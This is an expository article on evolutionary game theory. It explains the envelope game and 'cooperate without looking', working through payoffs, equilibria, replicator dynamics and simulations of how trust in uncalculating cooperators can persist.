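# Cooperating without looking: when ignoring temptations or partners' actions can be stable

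## Two things a cooperator can ignore: the temptation and the partner's record

"Cooperate without looking" is a strategy in evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of how behaviors spread or die out in a population when the success of each depends on what others do. A player who uses it helps a partner in every round of a relationship without first checking what they would gain by refusing. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak introduced the strategy in *Cooperate without looking* (2015) to explain why people place more trust in those who help without weighing what they give up than in those who weigh it before helping.

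"Cooperating without looking" opens with a request to proofread a paper. One colleague agrees at once, and another first asks how many pages it has. Both may well read it, but asking suggests that the second colleague would refuse if the paper were long enough. That colleague is therefore least reliable when the paper is very long, which is when the writer most needs help.

The colleague who agrees at once and the friend who keeps no count of favours ignore different things, though we would ordinarily call both of them generous and uncalculating. The colleague ignores how much work it would be to say yes, and so how much there is to gain by saying no. The friend ignores the other person's past behaviour, such as who paid for the last dinner or who drove whom to the airport. Such a friend may still check the diary before agreeing to help with a house move, and a colleague who never asks how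 long a draft is may remember very well who read their own last one.

The *temptation* is what a player would get by defecting (withholding help) in the current round. *Looking* means finding out the temptation before deciding whether to cooperate. *Observing the partner* means learning how the partner has behaved, either from the player's own dealings with them or from other people. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, uses this difference in source to distinguish direct reciprocity, which rests on repeated meetings of the same two individuals, from indirect reciprocity, which rests on reputation. A cooperator may attend to the temptation, the partner's record, both or neither.

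| | Observes the partner's record | Ignores the partner's record |
|---|---|---|
| **Observes the temptation** | A shopkeeper gives credit after checking how much money it would tie up and whether the customer paid last time | A driver lets any car merge, however its driver has behaved, but only when not in a hurry |
| **Ignores the temptation** | A colleague proofreads at any length, but only for people who help in return | A lifeboat volunteer goes out in any weather, even for the sailor whose carelessness caused the last call |

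The 2015 model concerns ignoring the temptation. In what Hoffman and his co-authors call the envelope game, player 1 may leave a sealed temptation unopened while player 2 watches and can end the relationship. Player 1 keeps the envelope shut because opening it could lead player 2 to leave. If player 2 stayed regardless, player 1 would have no reason to cooperate, since defecting gives player 1 a higher payoff in every round. The model therefore relies on player 2 closely monitoring player 1's conduct, and does not show that ignoring a partner's conduct is stable. Player 1 also has little of a record to ignore, because player 2 can only continue or leave and has no way to cheat.

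Hoffman and colleagues give examples that are broader than their model. For instance, they interpret friends who do not track favours as people who do not look. That may be right about some friendships, but someone who does not tally past favours may still know how burdensome the next one will be. In the Harvard Gazette's *Playing the 'envelope game'*, Hoffman was more modest about the model's reach. He claimed that it explains why people care about the motives of others, and pointed to older models of reciprocal altruism to explain why people reciprocate or do good in the first place.

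A whole group can also ignore partners' records if it has a rule against keeping accounts. Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), as a rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to expect it of them. A person who follows a norm against keeping accounts ignores what the individual partner has done, but still responds to what people in general do.

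### The donation game, played once and repeatedly

Theorists mostly study responses to a partner with the donation game, which is simpler than the game with envelopes. Each of two players decides whether to cooperate, which means giving up *k* so that the other receives a larger benefit *B*. Let *B* = 3 and *k* = 1. If both cooperate, each gets 3 − 1 = 2. If both defect, each gets 0. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −1 and the defector gets 3. A player earns 1 more by defecting whatever the partner does, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

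In the donation game, the cost and benefit are the same in every round and both players know them, so there are no unknown payoffs to check. The players can differ only in how they respond to each other. The game therefore suits the question of ignoring the partner's record, but it has no bearing on the colleague's question about page numbers.

Players can respond to past conduct only if the game repeats. Let *w* be the continuation probability, the chance after each round that there will be another. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − *w*), which is five when *w* = 0.8. It matters that the players don't know when the game will end. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain that if both players know which round is the last, rational players defect in it because nobody can retaliate afterward. The round before then carries no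 threat of retaliation either, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Three strategies are enough for most purposes. An unconditional cooperator cooperates whatever the partner has done. An unconditional defector never cooperates. A reciprocator cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the partner's last move, a strategy better known as tit for tat. With *B* = 3, *k* = 1 and *w* = 0.8, a player who uses the strategy at the left can expect the following totals over a whole relationship:

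| | Against a reciprocator | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reciprocator** | 10 | 10 | −1 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 10 | 10 | −5 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 3 | 15 | 0 |

When two reciprocators meet, each earns 2 per round for five rounds. A defector who meets a reciprocator earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, because the reciprocator stops cooperating after losing 1. An unconditional cooperator who meets a defector keeps cooperating and loses 1 in every round.

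Reciprocity works here because the relationship lasts. At *w* = 0.2, the expected length is only 1.25 rounds, so two reciprocators earn 2.5 each, less than the 3 from a quick defection. The two options earn the same when *w* = *k*/*B*, which is one third with these numbers.

### Nash equilibrium and subgame perfection

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. In a single round of the donation game, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. A player who switched to cooperation would lower their payoff from 0 to −1. In the repeated game with *w* = 0.8, two reciprocators are also in equilibrium, since switching to unconditional defection would reduce a player's total from 10 to 3 and switching to unconditional cooperation would leave it at 10. Two unconditional defectors are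 in equilibrium as well. The repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, some cooperative and some not, so showing that a pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium establishes that it could persist, but not whether it will arise.

Some Nash equilibria rest on threats that nobody would carry out. Suppose Ann has one chance to help Bob, which would cost her 1 and give him 3. If she refuses, Bob can pay 1 to make her lose 2. Suppose also that Ann's strategy is to help and Bob's is to punish a refusal. Ann gets −1, which is better than the −2 she would get by refusing, and Bob gets 3 without having to punish. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if Ann did refuse, Bob would get −1 by punishing her and 0 by doing nothing, so he would do nothing. If Ann foresees this, she will keep her money instead of helping him.

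Subgame perfection rules out such cases. A subgame is the rest of a game from some point onwards, when the players know every earlier move. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the strategies are a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach if they follow these strategies. In a game with a definite end, one can find such equilibria by backward induction, which means working out what the player with the last move would do, then what the player before would do given that, and so on back to the beginning. Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, solve a one-shot version of the envelope game this way. They start with player 1's final choice to cooperate or defect, use it to work out whether player 2 should stay, and then determine whether player 1 should look.

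Any strategy that depends on player 2 walking away works only if player 2 would really carry out the threat to leave. This matters because a partner who looks may still have cooperated so far, and leaving such a partner means giving up a benefit.

### Evolutionary stability, replicator dynamics and neutral drift

Subgame perfection is a standard for players who reason about each other, but evolutionary game theory doesn't require such reasoning. Individuals have strategies, and strategies that earn more become more common. The process may be biological, with payoffs measured in offspring, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) points out, "evolution" can equally mean cultural change, in which beliefs and norms shift over time. For habits such as proofreading without questions or keeping no accounts, learning and imitation are at least as plausible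 as inheritance.

In a population it is no longer enough that a switch brings no gain, because people may also make switches that bring no loss, and these can add up. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced a stricter standard in 1972. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. To state the test exactly, write π(S, M) for what a player using strategy S earns against a player using strategy M. Then S is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative M,

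- either π(S, S) > π(M, S),
- or π(S, S) = π(M, S) and π(S, M) > π(M, M).

While M is rare, nearly all the players anyone meets use S, so the strategy that earns more against S does better. The few meetings with M matter only if both strategies earn the same against S.

Reciprocators pass the test against unconditional defectors, since 10 is more than 3. They fail it against unconditional cooperators because both strategies earn 10 against a reciprocator and 10 against an unconditional cooperator, so neither condition holds. Unconditional defection passes against the other two strategies (0 is more than −1 and more than −5), but fails once more strategies are allowed. For example, a player who defects in the first round and then copies the partner never cooperates with an unconditional defector or with another player of the same type, and so earns the same 0 as the defector in both cases.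 García and van Veelen report that no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is evolutionarily stable when the available strategies are unrestricted. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence against any particular strategy. A strategy is better judged by which alternatives can enter the population and what happens after they do.

Evolutionary stability describes a population that has already settled. For the path there, the standard tool is the replicator dynamics. If a share *x* of the population uses some strategy, if its users earn *f* on average, and if the average over the whole population is *f̄*, then the share changes at the rate

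d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*f* − *f̄*).

A strategy becomes more common when it earns more than the average and less common when it earns less. One way to derive this equation is through imitation, which doesn't require anyone to understand the game. Each person picks another at random, compares payoffs, and, if the other earned more, copies their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference.

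In a population split evenly between reciprocators and unconditional defectors, with the totals given earlier, a reciprocator earns 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5 on average and a defector 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, so reciprocators spread. With only one reciprocator in ten, the averages are 0.1 and 0.3, and reciprocators die out. The dividing line is one in eight, so the population can end up all reciprocators or all defectors, depending on where it began. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) stresses that this dependence on the starting point limits what the replicator dynamics can predict. The equation also cannot introduce a strategy that nobody uses yet, because a share of zero stays at zero.

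It also leaves out chance, since it treats the population as infinitely large. In a group of 19 reciprocators and one unconditional cooperator, everyone earns the same, so the replicator dynamics predicts no change. But in a real group of 20, people come and go, and some copy a neighbour who is doing no better. Through this neutral drift, the number of unconditional cooperators may rise or fall even though neither strategy has an advantage. If nothing interferes, the lone unconditional cooperator's strategy has a one in twenty chance of eventually taking over the group. Because everyone keeps cooperating, the change would show only when a defector arrived. García and Traulsen found in simulated populations of 20 that this kind of drift can let defectors spread.

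## The envelope game: when cooperating without looking is an equilibrium

In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, the biologist Robert Trivers (1971) described a person who wrongs someone and then makes amends out of self-interest, without any feeling behind it. He argued that others should distrust such a person, because the same "calculating spirit" may lead them to cheat later, when circumstances are better for it, such as when cheating is hard to detect or the victim is unlikely to survive. The amends may be all that the victim could ask for, but the person made them only because doing so was in their interest at the time.

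Hoffman and colleagues present the envelope game as a formal version of this remark. Without a model, it is hard to tell whether refusing to calculate is worthwhile. Someone who never checks the temptation gains trust but passes up the rare large gains from defecting. It is also not obvious why a partner should punish someone for calculating if that person has cooperated every time so far.

### The four steps of a round

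A round of the game goes as follows:

1. Chance sets player 1's temptation, which is low with probability *p* and high with probability 1 − *p*. A card showing the amount goes into a sealed envelope.
2. Player 1 receives the envelope and either opens it or leaves it shut. Opening it costs nothing.
3. Player 1 cooperates or defects.
4. Player 2, who has seen whether player 1 opened the envelope and whether player 1 cooperated, continues or ends the relationship. If player 2 continues, there is another round with probability *w*, and a new envelope.

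If player 1 cooperates, player 1 gets *a* and player 2 gets *b*, whether or not the envelope is open. If player 1 defects, player 1 gets the amount on the card, *c*ₗ if it is low and *c*ₕ if it is high, and player 2 gets *d*. Hoffman and colleagues make four assumptions about these numbers:

- *c*ₕ > *c*ₗ > *a* > 0. Player 1 gains from cooperating, but within a single round always gains more from defecting.
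- *b* > 0 > *d*. Player 2 gains from cooperation, and a defection leaves player 2 worse off than having no partner at all.
- *p* > 1/2. Low temptations are more common than high ones.
- *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d* < 0. Player 2 would rather have no partner than an opportunist, who cooperates when the temptation is low and defects when it is high.

Under the first assumption, even a low temptation is a real one. Player 1 cooperates in such a round only to keep the relationship going. (In the one-shot version of the game, where there is no relationship to keep, a low temptation pays less than cooperating.)

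The rules also let player 1 avoid learning the temptation, and let player 2 know whether player 1 looked. In slides for a 2013 course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Hoffman and colleagues call these the key assumptions, and suggest that people might notice looking from a slow reply or from the questions someone asks. The game leaves out the possibility that someone could look and hide it.

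The running example uses *a* = 1, *c*ₗ = 2, *c*ₕ = 12, *p* = 0.9, *w* = 0.8, *b* = 1 and *d* = −20. In the proofreading story, nine in ten papers are short and the rest are enormous. The colleague gets 1 from each round of the working relationship, after the effort of reading, and could get 2 by dodging a short paper or 12 by dodging an enormous one. The writer gains 1 from a careful reading and loses 20 if the colleague lets them down. All four assumptions hold. In particular, an opportunist gives player 2 an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1 per round.

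### What each pair of strategies earns

A few of the many possible strategies are enough to show how this repeated game works. Player 1 can cooperate without looking (CWOL), cooperate with looking (CWL), act as an opportunist or always defect. Player 2 can be a watcher, who ends the relationship if player 1 looks, or can leave only after a defection, or leave after the first round whatever happens.

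Let *c̄* = *pc*ₗ + (1 − *p*)*c*ₕ be the average temptation, and let *n* = 1/(1 − *w*) be the expected number of rounds if player 2 never chooses to leave. Each cell below lists player 1's expected total first and player 2's second.

| | Watcher | Leaves after a defection | Always leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CWOL** | *na*, *nb* | *na*, *nb* | *a*, *b* |
| **CWL** | *a*, *b* | *na*, *nb* | *a*, *b* |
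| **Opportunist** | *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*ₕ, *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d* | [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*ₕ]/(1 − *pw*), [*pb* + (1 − *p*)*d*]/(1 − *pw*) | *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*ₕ, *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d* |
| **Always defects** | *c̄*, *d* | *c̄*, *d* | *c̄*, *d* |

When player 1 cooperates and player 2 stays, player 1 gets *a* in every round, for an expected total of *na*, or *a*/(1 − *w*). An opportunist whose partner leaves only after a defection has a shorter relationship. The relationship continues to another round only if the temptation was low, with probability *p*, and it also survives by chance, with probability *w*, so it lasts 1/(1 − *pw*) rounds on average.

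With the example's numbers, the table becomes:

| | Watcher | Leaves after a defection | Always leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CWOL** | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |
| **CWL** | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |
| **Opportunist** | 2.1, −1.1 | 7.5, −3.9 | 2.1, −1.1 |
| **Always defects** | 3, −20 | 3, −20 | 3, −20 |

Player 1 does best in the table as an opportunist, getting 7.5 from a relationship that lasts about 3.6 rounds and yields 2.1 per round. Player 2 loses 3.9 in the same relationship.

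A watcher leaves if player 1 defects as well as if player 1 looks, although the name suggests only a response to looking. The payoff table implies this because it gives an unconditional defector only one round with a watcher. If a watcher left only when player 1 looked, player 1 could defect without looking and collect 3 per round for an average of five rounds, or 15 in all, while player 2 lost 20 each round. Player 1 would then have no reason to cooperate. The course slides give the more exact rule that player 2 continues if player 1 has cooperated without looking.

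### The average temptation and the largest one

Suppose player 2 is a watcher. Cooperating in every round without opening the envelope is worth *a*/(1 − *w*) = 5 to player 1. If player 1 opens the envelope, the watcher will leave at the end of the round whatever player 1 does next, so player 1 does best to take the temptation, which is 2 nine times in ten and 12 one time in ten, or 3 on average. Defecting without opening the envelope also brings 3 on average. An opportunist gets only 2.1 on average, because the opportunist cooperates for 1 when the temptation is low instead of taking 2, even though the watcher will leave anyway.

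Player 1 therefore has no reason to give up CWOL if

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *pc*ₗ + (1 − *p*)*c*ₕ.

Delaying defection doesn't change this. A player who cooperates once and then defects can expect 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4, and one who cooperates twice before defecting can expect 3.72. Each further round of cooperation brings the total closer to 5, but it never exceeds 5.

Now suppose that player 2 leaves only after a defection, so player 1 can open the envelope without penalty. If the card shows 2, player 1 should cooperate, since the relationship is worth 5. If it shows 12, player 1 should defect. CWL can last only if player 1 would cooperate even then, which requires

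*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *c*ₕ.

With the example's numbers this fails, because 5 is less than 12.

However rare the large temptation is, an opportunist expects a higher total than a CWL player whenever *c*ₕ is more than *a*/(1 − *w*). The probability *p* cancels out when the opportunist's total, [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*ₕ]/(1 − *pw*), is compared with the CWL player's, *a*/(1 − *w*). If the temptation of 12 came only once in a thousand rounds, an opportunist would still expect 5.03 instead of 5. The opportunist loses nothing by being ready to defect in the other 999 rounds, because both players behave the same way in them.

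A player who looks can thus keep benefiting from the relationship until the temptation is large enough to be worth betraying their partner for. A player who doesn't look would have to defect without knowing whether the card shows 12 or 2, and would usually give up a relationship worth 5 for only 2. This is why the average temptation matters for CWOL and the largest one for CWL, even if the envelope can hold many different amounts.

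Hoffman and colleagues most expect to find CWOL where the value of the relationship lies between the two:

*pc*ₗ + (1 − *p*)*c*ₕ ≤ *a*/(1 − *w*) < *c*ₕ.

The width of this range depends on how long relationships last. With the example's other numbers held fixed, CWOL requires *w* to be at least 2/3, or an average of three rounds, while CWL requires at least 11/12, or an average of twelve. A relationship with an expected length of six rounds can therefore support cooperation only if player 1 doesn't look.

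Cooperation in this range requires that player 1 can avoid looking and that player 2 can tell whether player 1 looked. If the card were printed on the outside of the envelope, player 1 would always know when the temptation was 12, and would take it. If player 1 could open the envelope in private, player 2 could respond only to defections, and player 1 could expect 7.5 by looking instead of 5 by not looking. Cooperation would break down in both cases, even though the payoffs would not change.

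Under CWOL, player 1 still loses out in one round out of ten, cooperating although defecting would have yielded 12 and the relationship is worth only 5. Hoffman and colleagues use this to address an old question in psychology and philosophy, whether people ever help others without having some benefit to themselves in mind. They answer that authentic altruism is possible, because people who think only of those they help earn more trust, and this trust can be worth more on average than what they give up, even if their altruism occasionally leads one of them to a martyr's death. The argument separates a person's motive for helping from the reason the disposition survives, which is still that it gets rewarded. An individual altruist might go on helping if all the rewards stopped, but in the model CWOL lasts only while there are partners who stay with those who don't look and leave those who do.

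### Mutual defection is always an equilibrium

The same payoffs also support an equilibrium without cooperation. If player 2 always leaves after the first round, player 1 has only one round to play. Cooperating in that round gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and defecting gives 3 on average, so player 1 defects. If player 1 always defects, player 2 loses 20 under each of the three strategies, because player 2 leaves after a defection in all of them. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

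This equilibrium exists for any numbers that satisfy the assumptions, however long relationships last, because even the low temptation exceeds *a*. It is bad for both players, especially player 2, who can leave only at the end of the round and so cannot avoid the first defection.

### Why player 2 keeps watching

If player 1 never looks, player 2 earns 5 whether they watch for player 1 looking or leave only after a defection. Watching therefore brings player 2 no direct benefit, and player 2 might stop. But if player 1 knew that player 2 had stopped watching, player 1 would start looking.

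Hoffman and colleagues respond that watching is worthwhile if there is even a small chance that player 1 looks. In the example, a watcher who meets an opportunist leaves after one round and loses 1.1 on average, while a partner who waits for a defection loses 3.9. Watching therefore saves 2.8 each time player 1 is an opportunist.

But a watcher who meets a CWL player also leaves after one round and earns 1 instead of 5, a loss of 4. With these numbers, watching is worthwhile overall only if there are at least 1.4 opportunists for every CWL player. That seems likely here, because anyone who looks and sees a 12 does better by taking it. It would be unlikely in a relationship worth more than 12, where people who look have no reason to defect.

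The threat to leave must also be credible, even when player 1 has opened an envelope and cooperated anyway. Hoffman and colleagues prove in an appendix that CWOL can be subgame perfect, as can CWL and mutual defection. One way this can happen is if both players expect mutual defection to follow any look. Player 2 then leaves at once, because staying would bring an 80% chance of another round, in which player 2 would lose 20. Player 1 expects player 2 to leave after any further round, so has no reason to cooperate in one. Each player's behaviour is the best response to the other's. Unlike Bob, who had no reason to punish Ann once she had refused, player 2 has a reason to leave, because player 1 would defect in any further round.

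Player 2's loss from a defection, *d*, appears in neither of the inequalities for player 1, but it gives player 2 a reason to care about looking. Suppose player 2 loses only 5 from a defection instead of 20. An opportunist is then worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 per round to player 2. A watcher who leaves after the first round gets only 0.4, but a partner who stays until the first defection can expect 1.4. Player 1 still earns 7.5 from such a partner, so neither has a reason to change, and opportunism becomes part of an equilibrium. To exclude equilibria like this one, as Hilbe and colleagues point out, the 2015 model assumes that opportunists do more harm than good. Hoffman and colleagues also prove that CWOL can emerge only if this assumption holds. In the example, it holds if player 2 loses more than 9 from a defection.

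The two requirements together limit how often the high temptation may come up. Rearranging the inequality for CWOL gives

*p* ≥ (*c*ₕ − *a*/(1 − *w*))/(*c*ₕ − *c*ₗ),

which is (12 − 5)/(12 − 2) = 0.7. The assumption about harm requires *p* < −*d*/(*b* − *d*), which is 20/21, or about 0.95. The high temptation must therefore come up in no more than 30% of rounds but in more than about 5%. If it comes up more often, player 1 does better to defect blind. If it comes up less often, player 2 does better to put up with an opportunist and enjoy the cooperation until it ends.

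In the repeated game, a defection does the same harm whether the temptation is low or high. An opportunist defects only when the temptation is high, so a partner's decision whether to tolerate one depends on the harm done in those rounds. Hilbe and colleagues let the harm vary in their one-shot version and find that CWOL is most likely when defection hurts player 2 most in the rounds that tempt player 1 most. This may be common with favours. For example, driving a friend to hospital may well be most inconvenient on a night when no taxis are running.

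### When nobody should mind looking

You have no reason to mind a partner who looks if defecting is never tempting enough to be worth losing the relationship, that is, if *a*/(1 − *w*) > *c*ₕ. If the largest temptation in the example were 4 instead of 12, player 1 would cooperate every time, even after opening every envelope. Hoffman and colleagues give the case of a business partner who could cut you out of your latest deal. If the deal is small compared with the value of working together for years, it doesn't matter that your partner has calculated the gain from cheating, because they would still gain more by staying honest.

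A partner can also tolerate looking if defection does little damage, so that *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d* > 0. In their course, Hoffman and colleagues say that being principled is crucial in a boyfriend or girlfriend but not in a drinking buddy. A drinking buddy who cancels whenever something better comes up is still good company on other evenings.

It also matters whose interests a person is weighing. Hoffman and colleagues observe that voters distrust politicians who take their positions from opinion polls, but want politicians to think carefully about casualties before invading another country. A politician who studies polls is finding out how a position would affect their own career, which counts as looking in the model. One who estimates casualties is finding out how a decision would affect other people. Nothing in the envelope game gives player 2 a reason to object to this second kind of inquiry,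 and player 2 would often want more of it.

A player who doesn't look can't respond to a particular temptation, so only lasting changes in the size or frequency of temptations should affect CWOL. Hoffman and colleagues apply this to love, predicting that a single attractive alternative will not end it but that a permanent improvement in someone's alternatives may, such as when that person becomes unexpectedly successful. In the example, an envelope containing 12 changes nothing because player 1 never sees it. But if *p* fell from 0.9 to 0.6, making high temptations more common, the average temptation would rise to 6. This is more than the relationship's value of 5, so CWOL would no longer be an equilibrium.

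It is less clear whether the envelope game explains taboos. The psychologist Philip Tetlock describes "sacred values", such as life, honour and liberty, which people refuse to trade for money or even compare with it. Considering such a trade is itself taboo, even for someone who goes on to reject it. This disapproval resembles a watcher's reaction to a player who opens the envelope and then cooperates. If the game does explain taboos, they should occur where large temptations are rare and giving in to them does great harm. Hoffman and colleagues suggest selling a child or betraying a country as examples, but acknowledge that researchers have not yet shown that taboo trade-offs generally fit this pattern.

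They nevertheless conclude that laws forbidding taboo trade-offs, such as bans on euthanasia, are bad for society, because advocates of these laws gain a reputation for being trustworthy while everyone else is left worse off. The envelope game only partly supports this. It has no third parties who could be left worse off, but it does show that refusing to look can be wasteful for the two players. If the high temptation were 20 and player 2 lost only 10 from a defection, all the assumptions would still hold and CWOL would still be an equilibrium. Yet in a round with a high temptation, the players would get 10 between them if player 1 defected and only 2 if player 1 cooperated. If they could share the gain, both could be better off. But this example doesn't establish that any actual law is wasteful, and the argument also assumes that people support such laws in order to look trustworthy.

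### Richer strategies and uncertain continuation

The players have only seven strategies to choose from, which might exclude better options. If player 1 could look in some rounds and not in others, for instance, there might be equilibria with some looking under quite different conditions. Hoffman and colleagues consider a larger set of strategies in their appendix and prove that CWOL, CWL and mutual defection remain the only equilibria, as long as no strategy involves randomizing or depends on the round number.

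The second restriction excludes some arrangements that would work. With the example's numbers, suppose player 2 tolerates looking in every third round, but leaves if player 1 looks in any other round or ever defects. Player 1 can then cooperate without looking in the first two rounds, open the third envelope, defect if it holds 12, and otherwise start the cycle again. If player 1 also never cooperates again after a defection, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Player 1 expects 5.8 in total, compared with 5 from CWOL. Player 2 expects only 2.0 in total, and this falls to about 0.4 just before a round with looking, but leaving then would give player 2 nothing. So a partner may rationally tolerate a little looking, provided that both players keep the same count of rounds. A rule against ever looking is easier to agree on and to check, which may be a practical reason to concentrate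 on it.

The appendix also covers a version in which the probability that the relationship will continue varies from round to round, and player 1 learns its current value by looking. This is close to one of Trivers's examples, since there will probably be no further rounds with a victim who is unlikely to survive.

Suppose the temptation is always 3. One round in ten is certain to be the last, and each of the others leads to another round with probability 8/9, so the average continuation probability is 0.8, as before. A player who never checks which kind of round it is values the relationship at 5, which is more than the temptation, and so cooperates. A player who checks will defect whenever the round is certain to be the last, because defecting brings 3, cooperating brings 1, and there is no future cooperation to lose. For player 2, someone who checks is as bad as the opportunist, because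 both cooperate in nine rounds out of ten and cause a loss of 20 in the tenth.

Hoffman and colleagues suggest that this explains why people in laboratory experiments are generous to strangers they will never meet again. People may have learned not to consider whether anyone is watching or could repay them, because those who do consider it are less trustworthy. If so, when people get a chance to reward someone for helping, they should give more to a helper who believed that nobody could return the favour than to one who knew that somebody could. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and Ong in which participants did cooperate more with people who had helped a third party believing that nobody could repay them.

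In a truly anonymous experiment, no partner can see whether a participant has thought about being anonymous, so not looking earns no trust. The explanation therefore requires participants to carry over a habit that benefits them in ordinary life, where other people can often tell. A rival account, the social heuristics hypothesis, also relies on carried-over habits. It holds that people cooperate by rule of thumb because cooperation usually benefits them and deliberating takes effort. Both accounts predict generosity in one-shot experiments, so observing it cannot decide between them. But only the envelope game predicts that other people will trust a cooperator less for stopping to check.

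## How cooperating without looking spreads in a population

People can play the envelope game well without solving it. A colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper probably just feels that it would be mean to ask how long it is. In their course slides, Hoffman and colleagues accept that people copy feelings, principles and rules of thumb from one another, rather than strategies. But a person who feels that looking is wrong will act in line with CWOL. If people with this feeling do well and others pick it up from them, CWOL spreads without anyone choosing it.

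### The 2015 simulations

To test whether cooperating without looking could spread, Hoffman and colleagues simulated two populations, one for each role in the game. The first population used the four player 1 strategies from the payoff table. The second had three kinds of partner: watchers, tolerant partners (who leave only after a defection), and partners who always leave. Both populations followed the replicator dynamics, and each strategy's payoff depended on the mix of strategies in the other population.

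Suppose the running example starts with equal shares of every strategy. Opportunists then earn 3.9 on average, CWOL players 3.7, defectors 3 and CWL players 2.3, so opportunists spread fastest. But as they spread, tolerance lowers player 2's payoff, which helps watchers, and watchers in turn reduce the payoff to opportunism. The result depends on how fast each of these changes happens, so it has to be computed step by step.

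Hoffman and colleagues did this for 50 values of *a*, player 1's payoff from cooperating. For each value they drew 10,000 random starting mixes and recorded the shares after 1,000 generations. The populations settled into three patterns:

- **Mutual defection.** Every player 1 defects and most player 2s always leave.
- **CWOL.** Every player 1 cooperates without looking, and player 2s are a mixture of watchers and tolerant partners.
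- **CWL.** Player 1s are a mixture of those who look and those who don't, but all of them cooperate, and every player 2 is tolerant.

Each pattern was stable under the same conditions that make the corresponding pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. In the example, CWOL is therefore stable only if *a* is at least 0.6.

Whatever the value of *a*, a population that starts close enough to mutual defection will stay there. If more than half of all partners leave after the first round no matter what happens, a CWOL player in the example earns less than the 3 that a defector gets. According to the slides, populations reached CWOL "fairly often" where it was an equilibrium. This refers to the share of random starting mixes that lead to CWOL, but a new habit starts with a few people. A few CWOL players among partners who always leave would earn 1 each, while the defectors around them would earn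 3. The simulations show that CWOL can take over once it and watching are both reasonably common, but not how either becomes common.

### How many partners must watch

Not every partner has to watch for CWOL to last. If a share *x* of partners are watchers and the rest are tolerant, a CWOL player in the example earns 5 from either kind. An opportunist earns 2.1 from a watcher and 7.5 from a tolerant partner. Opportunists therefore cannot spread as long as

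2.1*x* + 7.5(1 − *x*) ≤ 5,

which means that at least 46% of partners must be watchers. The other two strategies are less of a threat. A defector earns 3 from either kind of partner, and a CWL player earns less than 5 if there are any watchers at all.

The required share rises quickly with the size of the high temptation. If the envelope sometimes held 6 instead of 12, 9% would be enough. At 20, CWOL would need 72%, and at 30 it would need 89%. The high temptation would still come up in only one round out of ten, but a tolerated opportunist can wait for that round.

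Cooperating without looking can therefore persist in a group even if some members don't care how others decide. These members benefit from the members who do care, because player 1s who cannot tell the two kinds of partner apart will treat every partner as someone who might care.

### Whether watching pays

Once every player 1 uses CWOL, watchers and tolerant partners earn the same, so nothing keeps the share of watchers above 46%. In *Cooperating Without Looking*, an unpublished early draft of the 2015 paper, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak describe how neutral drift could make tolerant partners more common, so that an opportunist who then appears does well. Tolerant partners would then do worse than watchers, and the share of watchers would start to recover, but perhaps not fast enough to save CWOL.

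With the example's numbers, the replicator dynamics bring CWOL back if the first population contains only CWOL players and opportunists. Suppose watchers have drifted down to 30% of partners when the first few opportunists arrive. Opportunists earn 5.9 on average and CWOL players earn 5, so opportunism spreads. But a tolerant partner earns 2.8 less than a watcher against each opportunist, so watching spreads too. Opportunists peak at about 11% of player 1s, when watchers reach 46%, and then die out, leaving watchers at 63% of partners. If drift had reduced watchers to 10%, opportunists would peak at 56% before disappearing, and watchers would end up at 86%.

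This recovery requires that some watchers remain. If drift has eliminated them, the replicator dynamics cannot bring them back, and in a small group opportunists might take over completely before the watchers recover. The 2015 simulations can't rule this out because the replicator dynamics leave out chance. Every simulated population also began with some of each strategy, so none had first gone through a long period in which nobody looked.

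Hoffman and colleagues' answer is that even a small chance of looking makes watching worthwhile. In the example, this is true only if there are at least 1.4 opportunists for every CWL player. Suppose a few CWOL players are always trying another strategy, and are as likely to try CWL as opportunism. Those who try CWL do badly as long as there are many watchers, and soon give it up. Those who try opportunism keep it up for longer, because they do almost as well as everyone else when the share of watchers has fallen to about half. Most lookers are then opportunists, which makes watching worthwhile. With the example's numbers, it remains worthwhile until about 97% of partners are watchers. Occasional experiments therefore push the share of watchers back up well before it falls to 46%, although very rare experiments may have too little effect to overcome drift.

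The answer is different when the relationship is worth more than any temptation. If the high temptation is 4 instead of 12, opportunism is less attractive and CWL is more attractive. The same calculation then shows that watchers lose more by leaving reliable partners than they save by leaving unreliable ones, however many watchers there are. This agrees with the simulations Hoffman and colleagues report in the draft. When they let new strategies keep appearing through mutation, CWOL no longer emerged where CWL was also an equilibrium. Their claim about watching therefore holds best where the largest temptation exceeds the value of the relationship, which is also where they most expect to find CWOL.

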